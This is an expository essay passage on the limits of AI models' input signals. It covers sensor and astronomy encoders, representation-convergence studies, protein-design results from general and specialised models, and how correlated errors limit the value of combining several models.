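Writing a signal out as numbers works acceptably when the signal is short. On 2.56-second movement clips, this method scored 60.4, against 65.4 with an encoder. But a ten-second heart trace with 12 channels came to 80,000 tokens, too many for the team to train on. *LENS* (2025) compared written numbers with an encoder, using the same 14-billion-parameter language model and data from sensors that track mental health. Summaries from the two methods agreed about equally well with clinical measures (0.583 for written numbers, 0.601 with an encoder). The gap was much larger on questions about single items, where overlap with the correct answers was 0.172 for written numbers and 0.603 with an encoder.

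The OpenTSLM comparisons include no dedicated sleep or heart model, so they don't show whether the combined system reads the signal better than a model trained on that signal alone. Five cardiologists reviewed OpenTSLM's explanations of heart traces. They approved of its use of clinical context, such as the patient's age, 85% of the time, but approved of its reading of the trace itself only 66% of the time.

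### A day on the wrist

*SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025) compared its model with encoders trained on sensor data alone. The study used 59.7 million hours of watch data from more than 103,000 people. Each day of data is a table of 26 features, such as heart rate and skin temperature, for each of 1,440 minutes. The encoder splits the table into 1,872 pieces, each covering two features for ten minutes. As text, the same day would take more than 200,000 tokens.

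One part of the training matches days with captions. In a batch of 1,024 pairs, let sᵢ be the vector for day i and vᵢ the vector for its caption. The probability that the model picks the right caption is

exp(sim(sᵢ,vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(sᵢ,vⱼ)/τ)

where sim measures how similar two vectors are and τ is a constant. Training raises this probability, and also the probability of picking the right day for each caption. A further network learns to write the captions.

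SensorLM could then name an activity by choosing the label whose vector was nearest to the day's vector. Across 20 activities, it was right 31% of the time when each activity was weighted equally. Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were given a thinned-out table of the same data, scored 5% and 7%. Random guessing would score 5%.

The encoders trained on sensor data alone came much closer to SensorLM's performance. SensorLM clearly beat them at recognising activities from a few labelled examples, but only roughly matched them at predicting high blood pressure and anxiety. The captions probably explain this, because they named activities but not medical conditions, and paired text seems to improve an encoder mainly at what the text mentions. When Zhang and colleagues trained a version on captions that gave only averages and trends, a simple classifier using its encoder scored 0.79 on activities,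 compared with 0.94 for the standard version (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For anxiety, it scored 0.67, compared with 0.65 for the standard version.

### Thirty-nine kinds of astronomical data

A model can also learn from several signals without any text. In *AION-1*, Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (2025) trained one transformer on 39 kinds of astronomical data from more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars. Each type of data has its own tokenizer. The tokenizer for spectra, which record how much light arrives at each wavelength, turns 8,704 points into 273 tokens, while single numbers, such as a brightness, are sorted into 1,024 bins. During training, the transformer receives some of an object's tokens and predicts others, so it needs no labels.

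The researchers then froze the encoder and trained small add-ons to estimate properties of galaxies. A score of 1 means the estimates are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. Redshift is the stretching of a galaxy's light by the expansion of the universe, and it indicates how far away the galaxy is. Star formation is measured relative to the galaxy's mass.

| Input | Redshift, 0.3 billion parameters | Redshift, 3 billion | Star formation, 0.3 billion | Star formation, 3 billion |
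|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness in four colours | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Brightness and image | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Brightness, image and spectrum | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Given only brightness, a model ten times larger did somewhat better on these two properties, though slightly worse on two others. Adding an image to the small model helped far more than increasing its size, and with the image, size made almost no difference. The larger-receiver argument holds in this case, and the remedy was to add an input to the same transformer.

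Whether AION-1 beats models built for one signal depends on the task. When given only the four brightnesses, its smallest version estimated all five galaxy properties at least as well as a standard model trained on the same brightnesses. On the spectra of stars, it roughly tied with a network trained on spectra alone, although AION-1 also received the stars' parallaxes, which indicate distance. It was less accurate at sorting galaxies by shape. Its best version got 87.2% right, while ZooBot, a model trained on about 300,000 volunteer-labelled galaxy images, got 89.6%. AION-1's advantage was largest when labels were scarce. It was already useful with a few hundred examples, while networks trained from scratch had learned almost nothing.

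Adding new inputs could also make the model less accurate. When data on stars from the Gaia satellite was added to the training data, the model's error on a survey of galaxies rose. Rare objects also stayed hard to find. Parker and colleagues used AION-1 to search images for gravitational lenses, which made up about 0.1% of the collection. The largest version scored 0.015 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, which was still better than any competing model.

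### Whether different inputs lead to the same model

All this work would matter less if models with different inputs ended up representing the world in the same way. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that they do, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. It treats images and text as projections of one underlying reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds brain activity as another projection. The hypothesis predicts that as models improve, their internal representations converge on that reality, whichever projection they learned from.

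Huh's team tested this on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turned each picture into a vector, and a language model did the same for each caption. For every item i, the researchers listed the k = 10 nearest pictures and the ten nearest captions, then measured the overlap:

sᵢ = |Nₖ(picture i) ∩ Nₖ(caption i)| / k

The final score is the average over all items, and chance would give about 0.01. Stronger language models agreed more with vision models.

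*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more data. With the original 1,024 items, one pair of models scored 0.135, meaning they shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. With 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of models given the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Two models may agree on a neighbour in a small collection because nothing closer is available. With more items available, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. The scores stayed stable when the researchers let the list of neighbours grow with the collection, so broad agreement survived.

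The upward trend also weakened with recent language models. It did not continue on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though it partly held on two older tests of language prediction. Short captions might have been the cause, so Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions stopped helping at between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares all distances between items, vision and language models then agreed only 51–58% as well as two vision models did.

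Other critics question the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a network's size affects some similarity scores. Correcting for this removed most of the evidence for overall convergence but left the agreement between near neighbours, which Koepke's team also considers coarse. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) shows that researchers can raise or lower the agreement by choosing which pictures to use.

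### Whether text can stand in for the other senses

Even if two models converged completely, sensors would still be necessary. Both models could have the same general knowledge of galaxies, but only one that received a particular galaxy's spectrum could give that galaxy's exact redshift. Huh's test avoids this problem by giving the language model a caption for every picture, usually written by someone who had already looked at it.

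The case for text is stronger for general knowledge. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Gwern Branwen argues that adding images and sound has not greatly changed how fast models improve with scale. He points out that language models already contain a lot of visual knowledge and that developers can easily connect them to vision models. He also notes that blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A blind astronomer can master the theory of spectra but still needs a person or a machine to read out a particular spectrum.

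Two models can store the same facts in different arrangements, so low agreement between their representations doesn't prove that a text model lacks visual facts. But a text model can learn only what people have written down, and hardly anyone writes down their skin temperature every minute.

### Choosing the measurements and finding the data

Someone still has to build the sensor and decide how often to sample it. The watches that supplied SensorLM's data take up to 200 measurements a second, or about 17 million a day. Storing them all would have used too much memory and battery, so the team kept only features calculated for each minute. These features summarise fast movements but discard their exact form.

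AION-1 has similar limits. Its data come from surveys in visible and infrared light, so adding X-rays would take another tokenizer, matched observations and more training. The data also include only objects bright enough to pass each survey's cuts, and matching objects between surveys may have favoured bright, isolated ones over those that overlap in the sky. What a model can learn from such a collection therefore depends on astronomers' choices about which objects to keep.

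Paired data can be harder to get than the signal itself. Nobody had captioned millions of hours of watch data, so Zhang's team generated captions from templates, using the measurements and the activities wearers had logged. *Sensor2Text* (2024) compensated for a shortage of wearable data by using a vision encoder to teach the sensor encoder. Satellites record enormous amounts of data, but labels remain scarce because they require physical measurements and observations, as Brown, Kazmierski and Pasquarella point out in *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025). To train models of how the physical world behaves, startups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

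Indirect pairs can sometimes substitute for direct ones. AION-1 never trained on images from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii paired with spectra from the DESI instrument in Arizona. It could still generate realistic DESI spectra from Subaru images, probably because other surveys in its training data linked the two.

### Inputs that a model ignores

A model given a new kind of input may not use it. *TimeSense* (2025) attributes this to how models are trained. When a model is trained to produce text about a time series, most of its loss comes from words it can predict from other words, so it gradually learns to neglect the time series. *When Language Overrules* (2025) found that models gave disproportionate attention to text over images, video, audio and time series. Padding the non-text input with repeated tokens made the imbalance worse, while compact descriptions of graphs reversed it. This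 suggests that part of the cause is information being spread over too many tokens.

Text can be the neglected input too. *Semantics or Structure?* (2026) tested three forecasting models that take both numbers and written reports. Changing only the content of the reports made no measurable difference to the forecasts.

Ordinary benchmarks can hide this. *MIRAGE* (2026) gave leading models questions about images without the images. In every combination of model and benchmark, the score without images was more than half the score with them. Lan and Walter (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, blurred and covered parts of images and found that models did use the images, but depended less on fine detail than their accuracy suggested.

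On the better questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra depended heavily on its visual input. It scored 53.6% on 522 tasks with the images or video and 6.6% without them. The few correct answers it gave without them are still worrying. One question asked what had created a muddy channel and what visible evidence supported the answer. Without the picture, the model correctly identified a flood as the cause and described "torn-away banks with exposed roots".

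Sometimes a model can ignore an input without performing worse. *MMTA* (2026) tests for this by retraining a model without each input. Removing an input only at test time measures how much the model relies on it, while retraining measures how much the input contributes. On one set of hospital records, leaving out the vital signs did not hurt performance, because the written report and the X-ray were more informative about the patient's prognosis.

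### Whether it is still one architecture

Strictly speaking, attaching an encoder changes a model's architecture, because the architecture includes how input enters. This is a different step from scaling, so the claim that scale alone adds no new kinds of input still holds. But the conclusion that a single system must stay blind also assumes that its developers will never change its inputs, and developers often do. AION-1, for example, is one network with one set of parameters, and it combines images, spectra and brightness measurements far more closely than separate telescopes could.

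Users of a network with more inputs still share blind spots, because they all depend on the same sensors, sampling choices and later layers. New encoders also don't fix failures of computation or learning. The models that failed on SpookyBench already had video input, and a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many swaps it can follow in one pass, whatever inputs it has.

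## Specialised models, and general models that call on them

A general model can also leave a signal to a specialised model built and trained for one domain's data. The general model then needs no new encoder, because it can run the specialised model as a tool, like a calculator, and read the result as text. Protein design is a good test of this approach. In 2026, laboratories made and tested hundreds of proteins whose shapes came from a general model, and more than a thousand that came from specialised models directed by a general model.

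### What protein models represent

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, so a language model can receive the whole sequence. Working out the shape from the letters is hard because amino acids that are far apart in the sequence may touch once the chain folds.

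AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, keeps a table with a list of numbers for every pair of amino acids in a protein, so the table for a chain of 150 has 22,500 entries. The network fills in the table partly from related proteins in other species. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other, and this leaves a pattern across the related sequences. The network then adjusts the entries until they are consistent with one another, since if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C. Finally, it converts the table into a position and orientation for each amino acid. AlphaFold learned to do this from more than 100,000 structures that scientists had measured, mostly with X-rays.

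RFdiffusion, which David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published in 2023, designs new protein shapes. To make a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, it places amino acids at random near the target and removes the randomness step by step until they form a plausible chain. A second model, ProteinMPNN, picks amino acids that should fold into that shape, and a structure predictor such as AlphaFold checks whether they would. The latest version of RFdiffusion works with individual atoms, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025).

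Text can store a shape too. A standard protein file lists three coordinates for every atom, and a language model can read it. But rotating a protein changes nearly every number in the file without changing the protein's shape. AlphaFold 2 works with distances and relative orientations, which rotation doesn't change, so it never has to learn that the rotated file describes the same protein. A general model has to learn this from examples or write code that measures the distances. The whole chain is in its input, so its difficulty with shapes comes mostly from training and computation. The exception is the related sequences, which it has to remember or look up.

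### Binders from GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that the company's models can design protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and general-purpose code. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), the model began one design by proposing how the new protein and its target, IL-7Rα, might interact. It then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction.

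A partner company, Onava, made 322 of the binders and tested them against five human proteins. It found evidence of binding for 35 of them, or 10.9%. Of these, 18 were for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that GPT-6.2 proposed the proteins' shapes, but a specialised model called SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids. Two specialised structure predictors, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, then filtered the candidates before Onava made any of them.

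In a second experiment, the model wrote new amino acid sequences itself, but for known structures. In the tests with the protein MDM2, 85% of these sequences bound, and in those with VEGF-A, 62% did. When the model redesigned the binding loops of small antibodies, 128 of 182 versions still bound. These rates are much higher because the model started from something that already worked. OpenAI tested both halves of the job in the laboratory, but not a complete design in which a general model did everything.

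The filters affect the success rate more than one might expect. Suppose 1% of a model's designs would bind, and a filter passes half of those and one in twenty of the others. The share of tested designs that bind is then

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 9%

If a better filter passes only one in fifty of the bad designs, the share rises to about 20%, even though the designs are no better. The 10.9% therefore measures GPT-6.2 and its specialised filters together.

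General models had their weakest result on structure prediction. When predicting whole structures from sequences, OpenAI's best internal model averaged a TM-score of 0.38, while ESMFold2 averaged 0.93. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and scores above about 0.5 usually mean that the overall fold is right. A model that can't predict proteins' shapes can still design proteins, because a designer is free to choose simple, regular shapes, while a natural sequence has one correct structure.

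On other computational tests, OpenAI's models beat the specialised ones. GPT-6.2 scored 93% on a test of fitting small molecules into proteins, while the specialised model DiffDock-L scored 50%. On a task that requires building a protein around a given fragment, an internal OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%, though GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. The comparison used the original RFdiffusion, which has had two successors. OpenAI warns that the models may have memorised some of the answers, because the test structures were public.

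### A general model directing specialists

A few months earlier, Anthropic's Claude had designed binders in a different way. Vonk (2026) describes the test in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*. Anthropic picked 16 targets and asked Claude for 30 binders per target, and two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the results. One target clumped together and gave no usable measurements. Over several runs, 354 of 1,320 designs bound, and at least one worked for 14 of the remaining 15 targets. *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the laboratories confirmed none of 90 designs for the other target, maltose-binding protein.

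Claude used specialised models to produce these shapes rather than drawing them itself. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, lists the models it ran, including RFdiffusion3, ProteinMPNN and ESMFold. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) also attributes the result to Claude's use of open-source models.

| Shapes from | Amino acids from | Main filter | Targets | Share that bound |
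|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion, 2023 | ProteinMPNN | AlphaFold 2 | 5 | 19% |
| GPT-6.2 | SolubleMPNN | Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 | 5 | 11% |
| Specialised models that Claude ran | Specialised models that Claude ran | ESMFold2 | 15 | 27% |

The 19% comes from the original RFdiffusion paper. Three of its five targets (PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA) were also among GPT-6.2's, and those three produced only nine of GPT-6.2's 35 hits. Some targets are much harder than others, and laboratories can use different thresholds for binding. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* gives 10–15% as a typical rate for such campaigns, which would make GPT-6.2's result ordinary. The table suggests that specialised models are still the better source of shapes, but nobody has run the three methods on the same targets with the same filter.

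Wilke (2026) argues in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* that Claude's high rate came mainly from one specialised model. Most designers were scoring their candidates with older structure predictors, while Claude used ESMFold2, released only a few months earlier. Wilke relies on an analysis by Brandon Frenz, a biochemist who designs binders. Frenz estimates that Claude used about a hundred times as much computation as the job required.

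### What general models have learned about proteins

General models have also learned some of what protein models learn, without calling on them. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026), Tu and Chen tested language models on little-studied protein families. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 guessed the next amino acid correctly far more often in real sequences than in shuffled ones, and did about as well as dedicated protein language models. Earlier Claude models showed a smaller effect, and the models tested from other companies showed little or none.

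The same paper summarises PG-LLM, a test in which thirteen general models ranked variants of a protein by how well they work. The models had only the sequences and a description of the laboratory test, with no tools or related proteins. The best one outperformed most specialised predictors that use sequences alone, but not the leading specialised model. Specialised models have improved too. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) presents one that raised the record on ProteinGym, the main collection of such tasks, to a rank correlation of 0.556, an increase of 0.038. A perfect ordering would score 1 and a random one 0.

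OpenAI's results support the same conclusion. GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 at ranking mutations by their effect on protein stability and GPT-5.6 scored 0.41, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). These models differ in more than size, so the gain might have come from more protein data or better training methods, but it does show that the weakness was not permanent.

Training a language model on biology does not reliably help. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) compared general and biology-trained language models on protein tasks without tools, and found that the extra training did not consistently help with questions in ordinary language. Designing binders was especially hard, and when the instructions specified a binding site, ten of the twelve models produced no design with a valid contact surface. A specialised language model still works in text, which may be why it has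 less of an advantage than a model built around distances and positions.

### Training on the record itself

Specialised models might keep a lasting advantage because of how language models learn. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) argues that language models learn from descriptions, and that descriptions discard data. Insurers, for example, keep tables of how the claims from each year grew over the following years. If an analyst sums up such a table as "loss development was adverse", a reader learns almost nothing else about it. The paper also cites experiments in which people tried to match wines to other people's descriptions of them. Even experienced tasters often did little better than chance.

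They turn this into a theorem. Let D be the record, T(D) a description of it, and q(D) the answer to some question about the record, with m possible values. The description leaves

η = H(q(D) | T(D))

bits of uncertainty about the answer. The probability that a model working from the description is wrong is then at least

(η − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

The first step of the proof is the data-processing inequality, which means that at least η bits of uncertainty remain after the model has answered. The second limits how much uncertainty a mostly accurate answer can leave. It takes at most one bit to specify whether the answer is right, and at most log₂(m − 1) more to specify the correct value when it is wrong. If a question has 1,025 possible answers and the description leaves six bits of uncertainty, every model is wrong at least half the time. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula.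 (The bound is empty when the description loses one bit or less, so it never applies to yes-or-no questions.)

Vandeventer and colleagues conclude that models for such work should train on the record itself. They cite AlphaFold as a precedent because it learned from protein sequences and structures instead of from papers about proteins. They also want models to give repeatable answers with well-calibrated estimates of uncertainty, and want those answers to be traceable to particular records, as regulators of banks and insurers often require. All three authors are affiliated with Duo Dimensio, a company that builds such systems.

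The theorem is sound, but it covers only models that are given only the description. A language model's training text also contains tables, computer code and complete amino-acid sequences. This is probably how some Claude models came to predict amino acids about as well as protein models do. The argument is much stronger for records that nobody publishes, such as an insurer's claims or a hospital's measurements.

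### Reading the record or writing code

Vandeventer and colleagues accept that people can put the record in the prompt for small tasks. For larger tasks, they argue that the model's learned tendencies still come from prose, that the record may be far too long, and that the output still can't be traced or reliably repeated. Whether those tendencies matter has to be tested case by case. In protein work, they seem to matter a great deal for predicting structures and much less for fitting small molecules into proteins.

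Length is the more practical obstacle, and their example is network security. In a dataset from Los Alamos National Laboratory, about 18,000 computers made some 24 million connections a day. A system called SENTINEL-RL looks for intruders moving from one computer to another. A specialised network condenses the connections around a suspicious computer into a fixed list of numbers, and a second component picks one of five actions. A language model only writes the explanation. On attacks it had not trained on, 91% of the system's alarms were correct and it caught 87% of the intrusions. The decision took less than a tenth of a second, and the whole process, including the explanation, typically took 6.3 seconds.

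This is good evidence that a specialised model can do the job, but the test did not include a language model making the decisions, so we can't tell from it which would do better. Wild is an author of both papers. In a more direct comparison in the OpenTSLM study, a small language model with its own encoder for brain waves easily beat GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had no training on the task, and it is now more than two years old.

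Another reply is that a general model can call on tools, so it need not hold the whole record at once. Vandeventer and colleagues call this the strongest objection and largely agree with it, because a general model that hands the work to a specialised one follows the division of labour they recommend. They object to the model writing its own code instead, because nobody can rely on it to write the same code twice.

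Their answer makes the position hard to refute, because any tool that works counts in its favour. It fits Claude's binders well, but not GPT-6.2's, because GPT-6.2 did part of the quantitative reasoning itself when it chose how the proteins might interact and wrote code to explore the possibilities. In many cases, people can also meet the objection about repeatability simply by saving the program, inspecting it and running it again on the same record.

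### Knowing when to call

The idea of combining many specialised systems is older than the current models. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with a bounded task. Some would build and improve others, and together they could do whatever a single superintelligent agent could do. There is already an example of one AI system improving others. In under four weeks, an internal Anthropic model rewrote the code of more than 30 specialised biology models, which now run about four times faster on average.

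But in the systems described here, a general model, a person or both must decide which service to use for each input. In protein design, someone who asks for a binder plainly wants a protein tool, and the hard part is choosing which one. Biomni, a biomedical agent from Stanford University that Anthropic describes, picks from hundreds of tools and databases after reading a request in plain English. Vonk writes that Claude, too, decided for itself which specialised models to run. Horsman and Wilke give a different account, and they seem to be right, because Anthropic published the prompt. It is about 30,000 tokens long, contains instructions on which tools to use and when, and names ESMFold2 as the model for scoring designs. So people made the most important choice, and it wasn't obvious, since Wilke had heard of ESMFold2 but didn't know that he should probably be using it.

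Knowing when to call a specialised model is harder if the request does not mention the signal. A user might ask what animals are in a recording made at 250,000 samples a second. A model with a 16 kHz encoder cannot detect most bat calls, but a fixed rule could compare the sampling rate listed in the file with the encoder's limit and run a bat detector whenever the two differ. A system could also compute optical flow for every video it receives, which would reveal many of the moving-dot pictures. These checks work because the type of file triggers them, so the model doesn't have to infer that it is missing a signal.

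Routine checks become expensive as they multiply, and they raise false alarms. If a system runs 200 detectors on every input, and each one wrongly reports a signal 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm on an ordinary input is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

assuming that the errors are independent. Somebody then has to decide which alarms to ignore, and may ignore the one that matters.

In other cases nothing in the input differs when the signal is present. Suppose the file holds only the low-frequency part of a recording, and the original is in an archive that the system could request. If the low band is equally likely to look the same with and without a bat, then

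P(call | bat) = P(call | no bat)

for any rule that uses only the low band, however large the model that applies it. The system can still check every file, or a random sample, but it cannot aim the checks at the right ones. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how common the signal is. If a check costs one cent and one file in 100,000 contains the signal, finding it has to be worth more than $1,000.

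A check can also fail because the specialist misses the same thing as the general model. Some proteins have kept the fold of an enzyme but lost its chemical activity. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* discusses the mistake of labelling these as working enzymes. A structure predictor would not catch this mistake, because the fold is that of an enzyme. The system would need to examine the few amino acids that carry out the reaction. Likewise, a general model that asked KataGo about a ring of stones would get a confident and possibly wrong answer.

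Every specialised model also depends on people having already found and recorded its signal. By the time DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, scientists had been depositing protein structures in a public database for about fifty years. If a signal has no such archive, a general model may have no specialised model to call, even when it flags that something may be missing.

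## Whether several models cover each other's blind spots

A system that sends every question to several general models does not need to choose a specialist in advance. A gap in one model does no harm if another model fills it and the system can tell which answer to trust. *Why the singularity won't be singular* recommended this kind of variety, and in 2026 several academic papers argued for it in more detail.

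### The case for many minds

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect advanced AI to be a society of people and software agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). They call the picture of one godlike machine mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue partly from history. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy.

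Their evidence from AI comes from inside single models. An earlier study found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write chains of thought that resemble debates between different viewpoints, with questions and corrections. The researchers strengthened this style and showed that it contributed to the models' accuracy on hard problems. This is good reason to think that internal argument helps a model use the information it has. But every viewpoint in the debate depends on the same encoder and training, so the debate cannot supply a signal that the model never received.

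Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) make a similar objection in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. If a model has never learned about some chemical interaction, its internal critics will generally lack that information too. They favor groups of models that really differ, which they argue would search more widely for solutions, pursue unpopular hypotheses for longer, and let cautious and speculative work go on side by side. They support this with cases from human science. In one, an influential 1950s study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of stomach ulcers, and most researchers settled on excess acid, but a few kept working on bacteria and turned out to be right.

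A theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 shows that, under certain conditions, a diverse group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individual ones. One condition is that whenever a solution is not the best possible, someone in the pool of solvers can improve on it. This assumes that the solvers don't all share a blind spot, so the theorem cannot show that diversity would remove one.

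Singer and Garzino Demo list three ways to make AI agents differ: more randomness in their answers, different instructions, and different training data or architectures. They expect the errors of different architectures to overlap much less, but report no measurements. More randomness and new instructions don't change the model's input or parameters.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat groups of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside scaling, new designs and AI that improves itself. They suggest a group could avoid the limits of any single architecture, such as narrow training data, by giving each task to the agent best suited to it. But they say specialisation in today's groups is often "superficial", for instance a general model with a different prompt, and the gains often come from doing work in parallel. They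 leave open how much a group of near-identical language models can add beyond the gains from parallel work.

Genewein and colleagues also describe a limit that most current models may share. Today's systems learn mainly from concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form new ones from raw data. The researchers think a large enough group of models might still go far beyond human ability, but overcoming the limit may take a different kind of training.

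### How often models make the same mistake

Whether a group of models covers its members' blind spots depends on how much their errors overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap on two sets of multiple-choice answers. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford. The other covered 349 models and 12,032 questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

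When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company overlapped more, and so did accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

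Recent models' errors overlap heavily too. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test on financial documents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each misclassified 35 of 483 passages, and 27 of those passages were the same. If their errors were independent, both models would have misclassified only two or three of the same passages. But only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models.

Overlap does not prove that the models share a flaw, since two students who have never met will both tend to miss the hardest questions in an exam. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. (Garg also co-wrote the earlier study.) On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. On Hugging Face, some remained, in clusters that seemed to follow developer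 and model family.

But as Jo and colleagues point out, the correction can hide the excess agreement it is supposed to measure. It estimates a question's difficulty from how many models miss it, so if every model has the same gap, the questions in that gap look hard. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement. It appeared only after they added other companies' models for comparison. When someone uses one model to check another, the check fails whether both models missed the question because it was hard or because they had the same gap. The cause matters for the repair, since a hard question may need only a better model, while a missing signal needs another input.

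In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared what models write when there is no right answer. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and compared the responses as vectors. Among the 25 models they describe in most detail, responses from different models were on average 71–82% similar by this measure. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

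Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the responses mentioned a river. They mainly object to how the original study measured similarity. Two responses to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ, and 20–32% of such pairs exceeded the study's similarity threshold of 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so this effect doesn't explain all of the similarity, but neither team collected human responses to the same requests. Changing the prompt also reliably made the models' responses more varied. None of this is strong evidence about blind spots, because two models that both call time a river may still receive quite different signals.

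### What averaging removes

Suppose *N* models each estimate a number, such as next week's hospital admissions. Each model's error averages zero and has variance *s*² (its average squared size), and the errors of any two models have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors is *N* variances of *s*² plus *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

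s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

The part that contains *N* shrinks as the group grows, but *rs*² does not. The table shows the share of *s*² that remains.

| Correlation, r | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | No limit on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

At a correlation of 0.6, ten models leave an error variance of 0.64 *s*², and adding more models never brings it below 0.6 *s*². The typical size of an error is the square root of the variance, so ten models reduce it by only 20%, compared with 68% if they were independent.

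*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question correlated with one another at 0.64–0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme questions. Errors were not noticeably more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families. Removing questions with suspect answers in the key, which could also make the models' errors correlate, changed the result little.

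The formula also gives the number of independent models a group is equivalent to, *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied nine models that judged the same 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

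In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, making the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites earlier research that found a correlation of 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 may come from how error is measured, because two forecasters who both give an event a 60% chance have the same error whether or not it happens. The human figures also come from a different study, so the gap between models and humans may be smaller than it looks.

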